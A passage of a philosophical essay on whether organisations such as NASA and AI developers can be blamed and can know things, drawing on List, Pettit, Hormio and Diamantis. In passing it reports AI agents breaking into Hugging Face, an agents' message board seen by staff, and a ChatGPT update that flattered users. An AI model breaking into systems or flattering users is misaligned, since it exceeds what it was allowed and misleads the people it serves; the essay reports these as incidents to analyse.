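Explaining a failure can also spread the blame to more people. Vaughan traces the pressure on NASA's engineers to bargains that politicians and agency leaders struck years earlier, and suggests that regulators could hold top administrators to account for setting goals that their staff lack the resources to meet. Organisations also have less excuse for drifting once earlier failures have been explained. When NASA lost Columbia in 2003, it already had a presidential commission's report on how it had lost Challenger. AI developers can read that report and Vaughan's 1996 book, so they can hardly say that nobody knew how drift works. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI safety community is far more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing was at a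 comparable stage.

In March 1986 one engineer told the Challenger investigators that the right thing would have been to do "everything within my power to get it stopped", then added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Rank helps explain why the engineer did not do more, but the first remark suggests that the engineer did not consider it a full excuse.

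## Can an organisation be blamed, or only the people in it?

In May 2003 Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation into the loss of Columbia, told senators why NASA had never obtained pictures of the shuttle's damaged wing. He blamed the system, saying there was "no one person responsible" but "a whole lot of people responsible". When NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, later called the failure infuriating, Senator John McCain replied that it was "equally infuriating that no one is responsible". McCain added that machines had not made those decisions and that someone was responsible.

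The two men disagreed less than the press coverage suggested. CBS News reported only that Gehman had said there was "not one person responsible", but the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript shows that he spread the blame among many people in the rest of that sentence. Neither man considered whether NASA itself could deserve blame in addition to its staff.

This question matters in practice for AI developers because outsiders seldom learn who made a decision. In its account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI does not name whoever approved the release. If only people can deserve blame, "OpenAI ignored the warning" is shorthand for a claim about some of its staff, and nobody can properly assess that claim without knowing who they were. The criticism can be justified without identifying them if a company can deserve blame in its own right.

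### The case for blaming the company

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, meaning a hierarchy that settles who decides what and rules for telling when a decision is the company's own. On this view, a board's vote to stop testing in Portuguese is the company's decision, but a sales assistant's insult to a customer is not.

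Christian List and Philip Pettit later built a more careful argument, which List sets out step by step in *Group Responsibility* (2019). He first defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals based on what it represents. Even a thermostat meets this definition, and a company meets it easily because it has forecasts, targets and staff.

The next step is to show that a company's agency is more than a figure of speech. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought a group's beliefs are only its members' beliefs under another name, so a determined working class is just many determined workers. List replies that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a reason to think they really are agents. This is suggestive at best, because a description can be useful to economists without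 being literally true. A stronger reply to Quinton comes from the way committees vote.

Being an agent is not enough for blame, since a thermostat can count as an agent but cannot be blamed. Pettit thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions. The choice must matter morally, the agent must be able to judge which option is better and have access to the evidence, and it must have enough control to act on that judgement. These are close to the conditions for blaming a person.

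Companies face choices that matter morally. They can also judge those choices, because any employee who can ask whether a launch would be wrong can put the question to a committee. The evidence condition raises separate problems about group knowledge, since a company's evidence is usually spread among its staff.

Some companies may have no working procedure for asking moral questions. List discusses the ferry company Townsend Thoresen, whose ship the Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List suggests that powerful organisations in dangerous fields should have to show, before they get a licence, that they can make moral judgements and act on them. Otherwise a company could escape blame because it was too badly organised to make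 such judgements.

The control condition is the hardest to meet, because people carry out everything a company does. In 1246 Pope Innocent IV argued on similar grounds that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body, which was only a fictional person. Pettit answers with the example of a sealed flask of boiling water. One molecule cracks the glass, but the heat made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, an engineer may press the button that releases a model, but the company has arranged for a colleague to press it if she is ill. The company is responsible for the release, though she is still responsible for carrying it out.

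A company has less secure control over its actions than heat has over the flask, because engineers, unlike molecules, can refuse to do their part. If enough of them refuse, there is no release. But the company's control is enough for ordinary purposes, since employees mostly do what their employer asks.

### How a committee can decide what its members reject

Suppose a developer's release committee has three members, Anna, Ben and Carla. A test has found a danger in a new model. Under the company's rule, the committee delays the launch only if the test is reliable (P) and the danger is serious (Q).

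| | Is the test reliable? (P) | Is the danger serious? (Q) | Delay? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes directly on whether to delay, the launch goes ahead by two votes to one. If it votes on P and Q separately and then applies the rule, it delays the launch, although only Anna wants that. The members hold the same opinions in both cases, so the voting procedure determines whether the company delays.

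The committee cannot avoid this by following the majority on every question, because it would then hold that the test is reliable and that the danger is serious, while denying that both are true. List and Pettit proved more generally that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and keep its answers consistent.

Suppose the committee votes directly on whether to launch, decides to go ahead, and the danger turns out to be real. Anna voted for a delay. Ben thought the danger minor and Carla distrusted the test, and both may have had decent reasons. But most of the committee thought the test was reliable and most thought the danger was serious, and the company's own rule treated that combination as a reason to wait. A critic could fairly hold this against the company, but not against any one of the three.

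A company whose committee votes on each launch condition separately can release a model that no committee member thinks is safe. Suppose the rule allows a launch only if the model's abilities are limited, its safeguards work and its monitoring is adequate. Each of the three members doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the launch, but each condition passes by two votes to one. List gives an example with the same structure, in which a court finds a defendant liable although none of its three judges would.

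Three people in one meeting would probably notice, but they might not if the conditions came up at different meetings. It also matters who chose the procedure. A chair who knew everyone's opinions and picked the method that would produce a launch has in effect made the decision and deserves the blame for it. If somebody wrote the rule years earlier for good reasons, no individual chose the outcome.

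The proof does not cover organisations in which one person's judgement settles every question. Since OpenAI's chief executive can overrule its safety panel, a bad release there could simply be one person's fault. The committee example fits the panel better than the company, because the panel has to combine several people's judgements.

### Do companies have minds to blame?

Manuel Velasquez, a leading critic of corporate blame, argues that people are to blame for what they bring about through their own intentions and their own bodies. In his view, a company has no body except its employees' bodies, and its supposed intentions are either those of particular people or a metaphor. He also thinks the metaphor is harmful because it lets guilty people hide behind the company.

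A follower of Velasquez could object that the committee example proves very little, because a coin can settle a tied vote and nobody thinks the coin is an agent. This is a good objection, and the best answer is probably that a committee can discover that its procedure has produced a bad decision and change the procedure, which a coin cannot do. If so, moral agency is partly a matter of degree, and a company that never reviews its procedures has less of it.

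Another objection is that companies have no feelings, whereas people who blame someone usually want the wrongdoer to feel guilty. List accepts that companies have no conscious experience, and concludes that they have no rights for their own sake, only those that it is useful for people to give them. But he thinks they can still be responsible, because none of the conditions for responsibility requires feelings.

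Guilt makes a person attend to the wrong they did, try to make amends and behave differently afterwards. In their 2017 article *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can be in a state that has the same effects, and that this is enough for moral agency even if the company feels nothing.

On this account, we should judge a company's remorse by what it does. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused much of its work and tightened its monitoring. A guilty person would behave in roughly the same way, but so might a company that was only afraid of regulators. Outsiders often cannot tell guilt from fear in people either. The apology that OpenAI's chief executive made to Tumbler Ridge is harder to interpret, because the company was also arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police.

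The most persuasive sceptics argue that, even if companies are agents, blaming one adds nothing once everyone understands how much its members owe to others. A fault that affects one user in a million is too rare for most people to worry about, but a developer with 500 million users should expect it to affect about 500 of them. People who make decisions on that scale have to take more care than they would in private life. Leaders must also design the organisation well, much as the owner of a dangerous dog must build a proper fence. On this view, the fault in the three-question example lies with whoever set up or kept a procedure that could lead to the launch of a model the whole committee distrusted.

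These individualists also point out that a company cannot feel the pressure of blame unless somebody in it does. Blaming every employee would include the cleaner and the engineer who fought the decision, but if no employee shares the blame, nobody has a reason to act on it.

This is right in many cases, since behind a bad procedure there is often a leader who wrote it, or who knew about its faults and left it alone. But a procedure can also grow out of many small changes, each sensible, without anyone designing the whole. Pettit adds that if only individuals could be blamed, people would have a reason to set up companies in which nobody knew or controlled enough to be at fault. Individualists can reply that setting up such a company on purpose is itself blameworthy, but they have a weaker answer when a company becomes like this by accident.

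List concedes that wanting someone to blame does not prove that anyone is to blame. He imagines an unforeseeable stampede in a town centre where neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, so no one is to blame. A company differs from the crowd because it could have noticed the danger and organised itself to prevent it.

Organisations also outlast their staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster. A manager who joined in the 1990s had not ignored the lessons of 1986 when they were new, but NASA had 17 years to act on them before the Columbia disaster. An individualist can blame a series of leaders for parts of this failure, but "NASA failed to learn from Challenger" describes it more accurately than any list of names.

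### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, blame may be hard to assign for two different reasons. Each person may have a good excuse, such as not knowing about the danger or having no power over it. Or some of them may be at fault, but outsiders cannot discover which. Philosophers tend to discuss the first case, but the second may be more common with AI developers, and publishing internal records would largely solve it.

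One familiar excuse is that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose all five directors on a board vote for a dangerous launch that needs only three votes. Each director can truthfully say that switching their own vote would not have stopped the launch. If blame required making a difference, none of them would be to blame for a decision they all wanted.

List mentions a better test, on which an act contributes to a result if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was sufficient for that result. Any three of the five votes were enough to approve the launch and two were not, so each vote was a necessary part of a sufficient set, and all five directors contributed. A director therefore can't be excused on the ground that their vote made no difference, though they might still be blameless if they had good reason to think the launch was safe.

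That excuse was weaker still for the managers who failed to get pictures of Columbia. Stopping a launch would have taken votes from three of the five directors, but one persistent manager might have been enough to get the pictures. NASA's list of the team that managed shuttle flights names 25 posts and contractors, so each could easily have assumed that somebody else was asking. But one person's blame does not shrink because others share it, so Linda Ham was no less at fault for stopping one request because Wayne Hale had been slow to act on it.

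Gehman was therefore probably right that a whole lot of people were responsible. This should not have comforted any of them.

### Finding the culprit and fixing the problem

The ethicist Patricia Werhane blamed both the institution and its members for the Challenger disaster. Sanders quotes her analysis at length in *Assessing Responsibility* and disagrees with part of it. Werhane traced the decision to launch partly to differences in how engineers and managers saw the risk, to their preoccupation with their own roles, and to a clash of cultures between Thiokol and its parent company. But she also held individuals responsible, arguing that the engineers let others manage them and should have gone public after Thiokol's managers overruled them.

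Sanders objects that investigators tend to lose interest in the institution once they have found a culprit, though he does not deny that people can be guilty. As Vaughan also argued, the next person in the job will face the same pressures. Sanders compares people in that position to the O-rings, which also failed under stress. He proposes that, if everyone agrees the crew's safety comes first, an agency protected from NASA's usual pressures should approve launches.

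Sanders also proposes a test for guilt, under which a person is not guilty if anyone acting responsibly in the same position would have done the same. The test is sensible but easy to apply too generously. Sanders suggests that any of us might have made the same decision under the same pressure. That may be true, but it shows only what people tend to do, and acting responsibly sometimes requires doing better.

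The Thiokol engineers do fairly well on this test. Between 14 and 22 of them had protested to their managers and to NASA, and most did not foresee a catastrophe. Whether they should also have gone public depends on how far the duty to speak up extends. The vice president of engineering does worse, because he first backed his engineers and then gave way, apparently without new evidence that the launch was safe. Another manager at the company refused to sign the release, so holding out was possible. Werhane seems right about the vice president but too hard on the engineers.

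The Columbia investigators took a position close to Sanders's. They held individuals responsible but did not expect that removing them would solve NASA's problems. They also told the White House and Congress to accept their share of responsibility, because their decisions had shaped the conditions in which NASA worked.

The Board did not say which individuals were at fault. The Space Review's *The Gehman Board*, a memoir by someone who worked on the investigation, explains that Gehman wanted NASA and Congress to deal with them. "The members of Congress will be the enforcers," he said. Most of his colleagues agreed, but some wanted to put more blame on NASA's past and current leaders, and worried that a vague report would make it harder for the enforcers to choose well. According to SpaceRef's *Transcript (Part 5)* (2003), O'Keefe had promised the senators that there would be "no ambiguity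 on this question of accountability" once NASA had acted on the report.

There was a practical reason for keeping the two tasks apart. Gehman admitted to the senators that the Board had promised witnesses confidentiality, as government safety investigations do, to learn things it could not learn in any other way. Senator Ernest Hollings was unhappy that this might keep evidence from Congress. Both had a point, since people say more when they do not expect to be punished for it, but evidence obtained this way may be no use for deciding who was at fault.

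AI developers face the same choice when they investigate their own incidents. The staff who saw the agents' message board in May 2026 are more likely to explain why they did not raise an alarm if they will not lose their jobs for it. But if a developer runs only this sort of inquiry, an outside body such as a court or regulator must have the power to collect evidence separately, or the people at the top may never be held to account.

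### Who inside the company is to blame?

List describes three ways individuals can share responsibility for what an organisation does, provided they act knowingly and voluntarily. They can carry out its decisions, authorise them, or design the organisation that makes them. The same person may do all three, and how much blame each role brings depends on the case.

Engineers usually know the most about a danger but have the least control over a launch. They are to blame if they hide a bad result, or if they help build something they know is unjustifiably dangerous when they could reasonably refuse. An engineer who clearly reported the danger and was overruled by managers is not to blame for the launch just because it used the engineer's code.

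Middle managers control what their superiors find out, so a manager who leaves out a serious finding can do as much harm as one who overrules it. Don McCormack had this control when he summarised the debris analysis for Ham.

Executives can be at fault in two ways, because they decide both whether to release a system and how warnings reach them. A chief executive who never heard about a danger has an excuse for the launch, but it is a weak one if they had made it clear that bad news was unwelcome or had let the team that used to report it disappear.

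Directors are further from the evidence and depend on what executives tell them. But they appoint the chief executive, and OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's release decisions. Directors are morally at fault if they hear only good news about a dangerous product for a year and never ask why, though their legal duties may require less of them.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, how blame should be divided within OpenAI depends on disputed facts. If OpenAI's leaders overruled the reviewers, as British Columbia alleges, the leaders bear most of the blame. If the reviewers decided against telling the police, the people who set the threshold for doing so should be questioned. Either way, if OpenAI was wrong to stay silent, a critic can blame the company now and wait for the courts to establish which of its people were at fault.

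### Does punishing a company hurt the innocent?

Velasquez's worry about innocent people is strongest when blame leads to punishment. A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money and may pass on some of the cost by dismissing staff or raising prices. A fine on NASA would have come from taxpayers or from the budget for making the next shuttle safer.

Other punishments also hurt innocent people. A court that sends a father to prison harms his children too, and most people accept this within limits. Shareholders have less to complain about than children, because they chose to take a risk and would have kept the profits if it had paid off. If a developer earned $100 million by launching before fixing a known fault, a $100 million fine only takes back money its owners should never have had.

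Anything beyond that needs another justification. Pettit argues that it gives shareholders a reason to put checks on management. This makes sense for a large investor who can vote out directors, but not for someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund. List also mentions restrictions on what a company may do. A regulator could stop a developer from releasing a certain kind of model until its testing was in order. That would address the fault more directly than a fine, but it would also inconvenience users who had done nothing wrong.

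Blame is easier than punishment to direct only at those who deserve it. The philosopher Virginia Held pointed out in 1970 that if an organised group is morally responsible for failing to do something, it does not follow that any particular member is. An engineer who argued against a launch can therefore agree that the company behaved badly without admitting any fault.

Punishing the company also does not settle what should happen to the people who ran it. An executive who approved a reckless launch loses little when the company is fined, unless the executive owns a lot of its shares. If the fine is the only penalty, the shareholders pay for the executive's decision, and the executive may stay in charge of later launches.

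## When does an organisation know, and when is ignorance no excuse?

People who blame a company for ignoring a danger usually assume that the company knew about it. Organisations often answer that some of their staff knew but the organisation itself did not. Twenty-one young people sued the United States in 2015, alleging that it had allowed the use of fossil fuels despite knowing for over fifty years that they were changing the climate. The Department of Justice replied in January 2017 that "some officials and persons employed by the federal government" had been aware of the climate research for that long. But it said that the term "United States" was vague and that the defendants could not attribute knowledge to it.

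In *Institutional knowledge and its normative implications*, the philosopher Säde Hormio argues that institutions can know things, and that they know more than they usually admit.

### Who has to know?

On Hormio's view, an institution knows something when the members whose work calls for that knowledge have it, and when it is attached to the right roles and lines of communication. This doesn't depend simply on how many members know. If 300 of an institution's 500 members each know about a danger, but don't realise that the others know and haven't told the executives, the institution does not know about it. But a university knows about an obscure frog if a single biologist there studies it and the relevant managers know that they employ such a specialist.

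This makes sense if what an institution knows is what it can use. The university can put a journalist through to the frog specialist, but nobody in charge of the 300 has any reason to ask them anything. Hormio gives a similar example of a phone repair company whose five engineers all know that one of them is installing malware on customers' phones. The company knows about the malware if the five own it, but not if a sixth person owns it and the engineers keep quiet.

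Her account also explains why a company can know something that its leaders don't. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot gives out a recipe for poison gas, and tells a team leader whose job is to pass such results on. The company then probably knows about the problem, even if the team leader never tells the release committee.

The verdict on the 300 is harder to accept. If most of a developer's engineers had privately noticed that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, few people would accept the company's ignorance as an excuse. Hormio could reply that the company can still be faulted, because its reporting must be badly flawed if 300 people notice a danger and none of them mentions it. The company's critics should then say that it ought to have known, which is usually enough for blame.

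An institution's knowledge can also be more or less secure. In one of Hormio's examples, three spies each know either the target, the method, or the time and place of an assignment. Together they can carry it out, so the ring has what she calls operating knowledge, but none of them could say what the assignment is. Shared knowledge, which members can pool and reflect on, is more secure. A university can safely rely on one person for its knowledge of frogs, but if only one tester at a developer knows about a serious danger, the developer may lose that knowledge when the tester resigns.

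### Adding up what employees know

Courts also have to decide what companies know, because many crimes require knowledge. Most American courts use an old rule that a company knows whatever an employee learns on the job. To convict the company, prosecutors must find one employee who knew everything the crime requires.

Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, illustrates the problem with the one-employee rule using the example of a gas pipeline that explodes and kills several people. The office staff knew the legal safety standards, and the field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline. Under the rule, the company did not knowingly break the standards, because no single employee knew both. This holds whether the two groups failed to talk because of a technical fault or because an executive worried about prosecution had cut the link between them. The rule therefore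 gives companies a reason to divide information among their employees.

Some courts have tried to close this gap by adding up what all the employees knew, an approach called the collective knowledge doctrine. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and tellers had separately cashed cheques for one customer that together exceeded that amount. Another employee knew the reporting rule but not the transactions. The employees were acquitted because none of them knew all the relevant facts, but the appeal court upheld the bank's conviction.

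Few courts have followed this example. Critics object that it punishes a company for knowing something when its real fault was poor communication, which is only negligence. One court worried that attributing every employee's knowledge to a company "would likely paralyze" it.

Diamantis's more basic objection is that the doctrine confuses information with knowledge. Someone handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether the total is at least five dollars. But most people don't know the answer until they add up the amounts, which come to $4.94.

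Suppose one bank teller pays a customer $5,500, a teller at another branch pays the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows that withdrawals over $10,000 must be reported. Adding up their knowledge gives the bank three facts, but none of them is that it must file a report. Somebody still has to notice that the customer is the same and add the two amounts. Diamantis points out in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that courts state the doctrine as simple addition but apply it as if the bank had also drawn the conclusion. Without a limit on which conclusions count, a company would be treated as knowing everything that follows from what its employees know, just as anyone who knew the axioms of geometry would be treated as knowing every theorem.

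Diamantis proposes that a court treat a company as knowing a conclusion only if reaching it would take relatively little effort and a large majority of comparable companies could have done so. Effort is what it would cost the company to run a system that gathered the information and put some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. The second condition, obviousness, depends on how many comparable companies have such a system.

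The rules give different answers to the question of whether the organisation knows:

| What employees know | One-employee rule | Collective knowledge, as courts apply it | Hormio | Diamantis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 500 learn of a danger at work and tell nobody | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One recognised specialist knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two tellers and a colleague each know a part, and nothing connects them | No | Yes | No | Depends on effort and obviousness |

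The obviousness test could be too lenient on AI developers. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and if all of them neglect the same check, its result is not obvious for any of them. The law would then treat companies in a careless industry as knowing less than companies in a careful one. It also seems odd to say that a company knew something that it could easily have worked out but never did. Diamantis can accept this, because criminal courts already treat some states of mind as knowledge when they are equally blameworthy. Moral critics don't need to call this knowledge. They can use Hormio's account to decide what a company knew, and effort and obviousness to help decide what it should have known.

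### Does a company know what only its software has recorded?

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged the growing danger in his conversations with ChatGPT. If no employee read the flags, it is not clear that OpenAI knew about him.

Hormio counts files and software as part of what an institution knows if the executives, senior managers or staff who need the contents can get at them. Files buried in a basement count as lost knowledge. By this standard, a company would know about every flag that its safety staff could look up. That seems too broad, because a librarian can take down any book in the building without knowing what is in all of them, and a large developer's logs hold far more than a library does.

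A flag that nobody has read is better described as information than as knowledge. Even Diamantis's proposal does not clearly cover it, because the proposal starts from what employees know and draws inferences from that, and no employee yet knows what an unread flag contains.

Whether the company knows depends largely on what the software does with the flag. If it sends an alert to someone whose job is to read alerts, the company knows once that person has read it. If it only stores the flag, the company has a record it could consult. The hardest case is software that acts on the flag by itself, for example by showing the user a helpline number. The company then resembles the spy ring, because it responds to a danger that none of its members could describe.

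A developer in this position knows that some of its users are at risk, because somebody at the company decided that users might be in danger, chose the signs to look for and approved the response. The company can count these users if it wants to, though it does not know that a particular boy is one of them. Its general knowledge gives it a reason to find out who is in danger and whether the response is working, but does not prove that it ignored the boy.

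### When not knowing is a fault

The philosopher Holly Smith gave the standard analysis of culpable ignorance in 1983. Suppose a doctor misreads a patient's chart, misses an allergy and gives a treatment that kills the patient. In Smith's account, giving the treatment is the unwitting act, because the doctor does not realise that it is wrong. Misreading the chart is the "benighting act", the earlier failure that caused the doctor's ignorance. *Collective culpable ignorance* (de Haan, 2021) explains that the doctor is to blame for the death only because the doctor is to blame for the ignorance. If a junior colleague had forgotten to record the allergy instead, the doctor would have an excuse.

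Philosophers disagree about what makes the earlier failure blameworthy. Gideon Rosen holds that people have procedural obligations to inform themselves before they act, but that ignorance is culpable only if it stems from an earlier occasion when they knew they ought to do something and did not do it. On his view, a doctor who sincerely believed that a quick glance was enough would escape blame, unless an earlier lapse of this kind explained the belief.

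This would excuse much of what goes wrong in organisations, where people who have stopped worrying about a problem rarely think they ought to be checking it. William FitzPatrick replies that ignorance can also be culpable when it comes from vices such as overconfidence, laziness, dismissiveness or incuriosity, even if the person never notices them. He seems to be right, at least about people in charge of dangerous technology, because otherwise the most complacent manager would have the best excuse.

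Rosen's view has some force for individuals, who may be unable to see their own complacency. A company has less of an excuse, because it can pay someone to look for it. Hormio argues more generally that institutions have fewer excuses for ignorance than individuals do. They can pool their members' skills, fund research, hire experts and give people working hours to think a problem through. But an institution only has to understand what is relevant to its work. A library does not have to understand mortgage lending, but a bank that lends on houses does. A chatbot developer can likewise be expected to find out how people use chatbots.

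A company may know that it is ignorant of something and decide that finding out would cost too much. Hormio's *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* gives the example of an electronics company that changes its supplier at the last minute to cut costs. The new factory rushes the order, some of the toasters have loose wires, and a customer's house catches fire. The saleswoman has an excuse because she sold the toaster in good faith. The company may have no excuse, even if it calculated carefully before deciding against more safety checks, because the calculation involves a moral judgement about how much a customer's safety is worth.

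### Ignorance that belongs to the group

Sometimes every member of a group has an excuse for not knowing something, but the group itself does not. De Haan imagines John and Eve, two scientists in an organisation that protects the world from disease. John discovers that a virus becomes deadly under certain conditions, and Eve discovers that those conditions are about to arise in a particular place. Each keeps quiet for fear that somebody will steal the result, and they fail to prevent an outbreak that they could have stopped.

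John and Eve can each say that they had no way of predicting the outbreak without the other's result. But they can't use this excuse together, because they could easily have predicted it if they had talked. De Haan concludes that each is to blame for not sharing, and that they are jointly to blame for failing to foresee the outbreak. The same could happen at a developer if one team knew that a model's safeguards weakened in long conversations and another knew that distressed teenagers had very long ones.

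Nathan Biebel's Group Justification Thesis offers a more general test for companies and other group agents. On this view, ignorance excuses a group only if the ignorance is justified, and a group is culpable despite its ignorance only if the ignorance is unjustified. The test has three parts:

- **Evidence held:** the group's belief must fit the evidence that it actually has.
- **Inquiries owed:** the group must have taken the steps that it was obliged to take to find out more.
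- **Stakes:** the worse and the more likely the harm if the group is wrong, the more it must do to check.

The last part explains why some easy checks are optional. A guest who makes tea from a box the host was secretly saving for a present could have asked first, and a doctor could have read the patient's chart. Only the doctor had to check, because a mistake could kill someone. The harm must also be reasonably likely, so parents don't have to test a child for a new allergy before every peanut butter sandwich.

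Groups also owe a kind of inquiry that individuals don't, because they have to get information to the people who make decisions. In one of Biebel's examples, a safety inspector discovers that a new line of brake pads cracks in cold weather and sends a warning through the company's ancient messaging system. The system produces so many meaningless error messages that the managers ignore everything it sends, including the warning, and approve the brake pads. Although the inspector did his job, the company's ignorance is culpable because the managers knew that the system barely worked and did nothing about it. Developers that rely on automated alerts can easily have the same problem.

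Biebel also argues that a company can be culpably ignorant when none of its members is. In Biebel's example, Calvin runs a company's project to develop an artificial hip. The company's own tests give him very good reason to think the hip is safe, but company policy also requires independent tests, which would be slow and cost him a bonus. The board trusts his judgement and lets him skip them. The company sells the hip, and independent test results later reveal a risk of deadly infection.

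Biebel argues that Calvin was justified in personally believing that the hip was safe, because little depends on what he thinks as a private individual, but that the company was not justified in believing it, because patients' lives depended on the company's belief. The company is therefore culpably ignorant of the danger, although nobody in it is culpable for that ignorance. Calvin and the board are still to blame for knowingly setting aside a safety rule, so the example leaves open whether a company can be to blame when nobody in it is.

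Dividing Calvin into a private person and a company man is somewhat artificial, since he had no private use for an opinion about the hip. Many philosophers would also deny that the stakes affect whether a belief is justified, because the same test results support the same conclusion whoever gets hurt. They could say that Calvin and the company were both justified in believing the hip safe, but not yet in selling it. On either view, a manager who skips a required test can't excuse the launch by saying that the existing evidence was convincing, though this leaves open how strong the evidence has to be.

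### Arranging not to know

Wilful ignorance is worse than carelessness because the person suspects the truth. The US Supreme Court allows courts to treat it as knowledge only if the defendant believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately acted to avoid learning it.

This definition fits individuals better than organisations, where one person may suspect the truth while another is ignorant of it. The executive who stops a pipeline company's lawyers and field staff from communicating is keeping other people from finding out. As Diamantis notes, the legal rule probably would not apply, because the executive is not avoiding the knowledge personally. Morally, this looks just as bad as knowing, because the company has acted on one member's suspicion to keep the others ignorant.

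Often nobody gives such an order. Diamantis observes that experienced middle managers know what their superiors want and don't want to hear. Hormio, drawing on work by the management scholar Joanne Roberts, describes how organisations suppress knowledge through taboo, denial and secrecy. Staff may learn not to mention bullying, for example, or a committee may disregard contrary evidence to keep its decision unanimous. The vices that FitzPatrick finds in individuals can arise in a company this way. Its staff may all be curious, but if asking awkward questions damages careers, the company will behave as if it were incurious.

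A developer that never tests its chatbot for some danger because nobody thought of it may be negligent, but it is not wilfully ignorant. To call its ignorance wilful, a critic should be able to show that somebody suspected what the test would find and helped to prevent the test. This is hard to prove when the subject is taboo, because people can avoid the test without writing anything down.

### Was NASA playing Russian roulette?

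Blame also depends on how well the people who took a risk understood it. An agent causes harm knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen. They are reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without justification, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk that a reasonable agent would have noticed. Recklessness is normally worse than negligence, so it matters whether managers sincerely believed their systems were safe.

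After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman accused NASA of what sounds like recklessness. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared its trust in earlier flights with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is no reason to feel safe about the next. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he thought the agency had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

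The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison 17 years later. It argued that the launches look like Russian roulette only in hindsight, because a player knows that death may be imminent and pulls the trigger anyway. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and each time they concluded that the known flaw was minor. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, reports that Diane Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing this reply. The reply is therefore not independent support for her conclusion that the Challenger disaster was a mistake.

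The Board was probably right about what most managers believed, but Feynman's main point was about the evidence. A flight that succeeded despite damage to its seals may still have been dangerous, whatever managers believed. People could also have seen the flaw in NASA's reasoning without hindsight. Officials noted that gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge where an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

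Feynman also examined the formula NASA used to predict the erosion. Some of the data points behind it were about twice as high as the curve the engineers had fitted, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. NASA's staff had these figures before the launch.

In a passage that Laboratorium (2003) quotes from the end of his appendix, Feynman allowed that the managers might have "sincerely believed" their claims about the shuttle's reliability. But he thought this would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers, which would itself be a failure.

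Columbia fits this pattern. After the accident, the shuttle programme manager told reporters that managers had been "comfortable" with their earlier assessments of the foam, and he still doubted that foam was the cause. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found no trail of documents showing growing alarm about foam, like the one the booster engineers left before Challenger. Most of NASA's managers probably did think the foam was harmless.

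The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA never tested what would happen if foam from the ramp hit the front edge of a wing, although foam had repeatedly broken off. By Biebel's standard, NASA had not inquired enough to justify believing that foam was harmless, because a test was possible and the lives of every crew depended on the answer. The evidence NASA already had may not have justified that belief either, since the shuttle's design had never allowed for such debris.

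The managers' sincerity therefore reduces the fault from recklessness to negligence, and also moves it to an earlier time. NASA failed mainly by not running the test, rather than by deciding to launch Columbia on a particular day. The blame is not necessarily slight, because although a single reckless decision is usually worse than a single negligent one, NASA had about two decades to run the test.

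Linda Ham's conduct during the flight is closer to recklessness. She did not revive the request for pictures of the wing even after colleagues had told her that foam could destroy a shuttle. Nothing shows that she suspected a hole in the wing, so she was probably not wilfully ignorant. But unlike managers who thought foam was always harmless, she knew that the general danger was real.

### The flags on Adam Raine's account

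Little has been established about what OpenAI knew of Adam Raine. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help, which suggests the company knew some users were in danger. His family says self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold, but it has not been established that any employee saw them.

Suppose the family's figure is correct and no employee saw the flags. In that case, OpenAI had evidence that Raine was in growing danger but did not know that he was. A belief that his conversations needed no attention would not have fitted that evidence.

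Whether OpenAI owed him a closer look depends partly on how much effort it would have taken. Its software had already flagged the worrying messages, which was the difficult part. Counting the flags on each account and raising an alarm when the number climbed would have cost little, although paying trained people to respond would have cost more. To compare OpenAI with its peers, we would need to know what other chatbot companies did with such flags at the time. Even if none of them did better, the stakes were high enough that OpenAI needed to do more than was usual in the industry.

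OpenAI's best defence is probably privacy. Hormio accepts that institutions should sometimes keep knowledge fragmented to protect people's privacy, and many teenagers would hate strangers reading their conversations. But this is mainly an argument against letting staff read conversations freely. It is a weaker argument against software that stops a dangerous conversation, or against showing a few of the most alarming cases to a trained reviewer.

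On these assumptions, OpenAI's ignorance looks unjustified and its fault looks like negligence. It would be recklessness if, as the family alleges, managers knew that people with rising numbers of flags were continuing such conversations and accepted the risk to keep them engaged. It would be hard to show that OpenAI caused harm knowingly, because the family would have to show that managers were practically certain that their own product was adding to the number of users who die by suicide. Being almost certain that some users will die by suicide would not be enough, since any company with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain of that, whatever it does.

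## When is it wrong to go ahead despite a warning?

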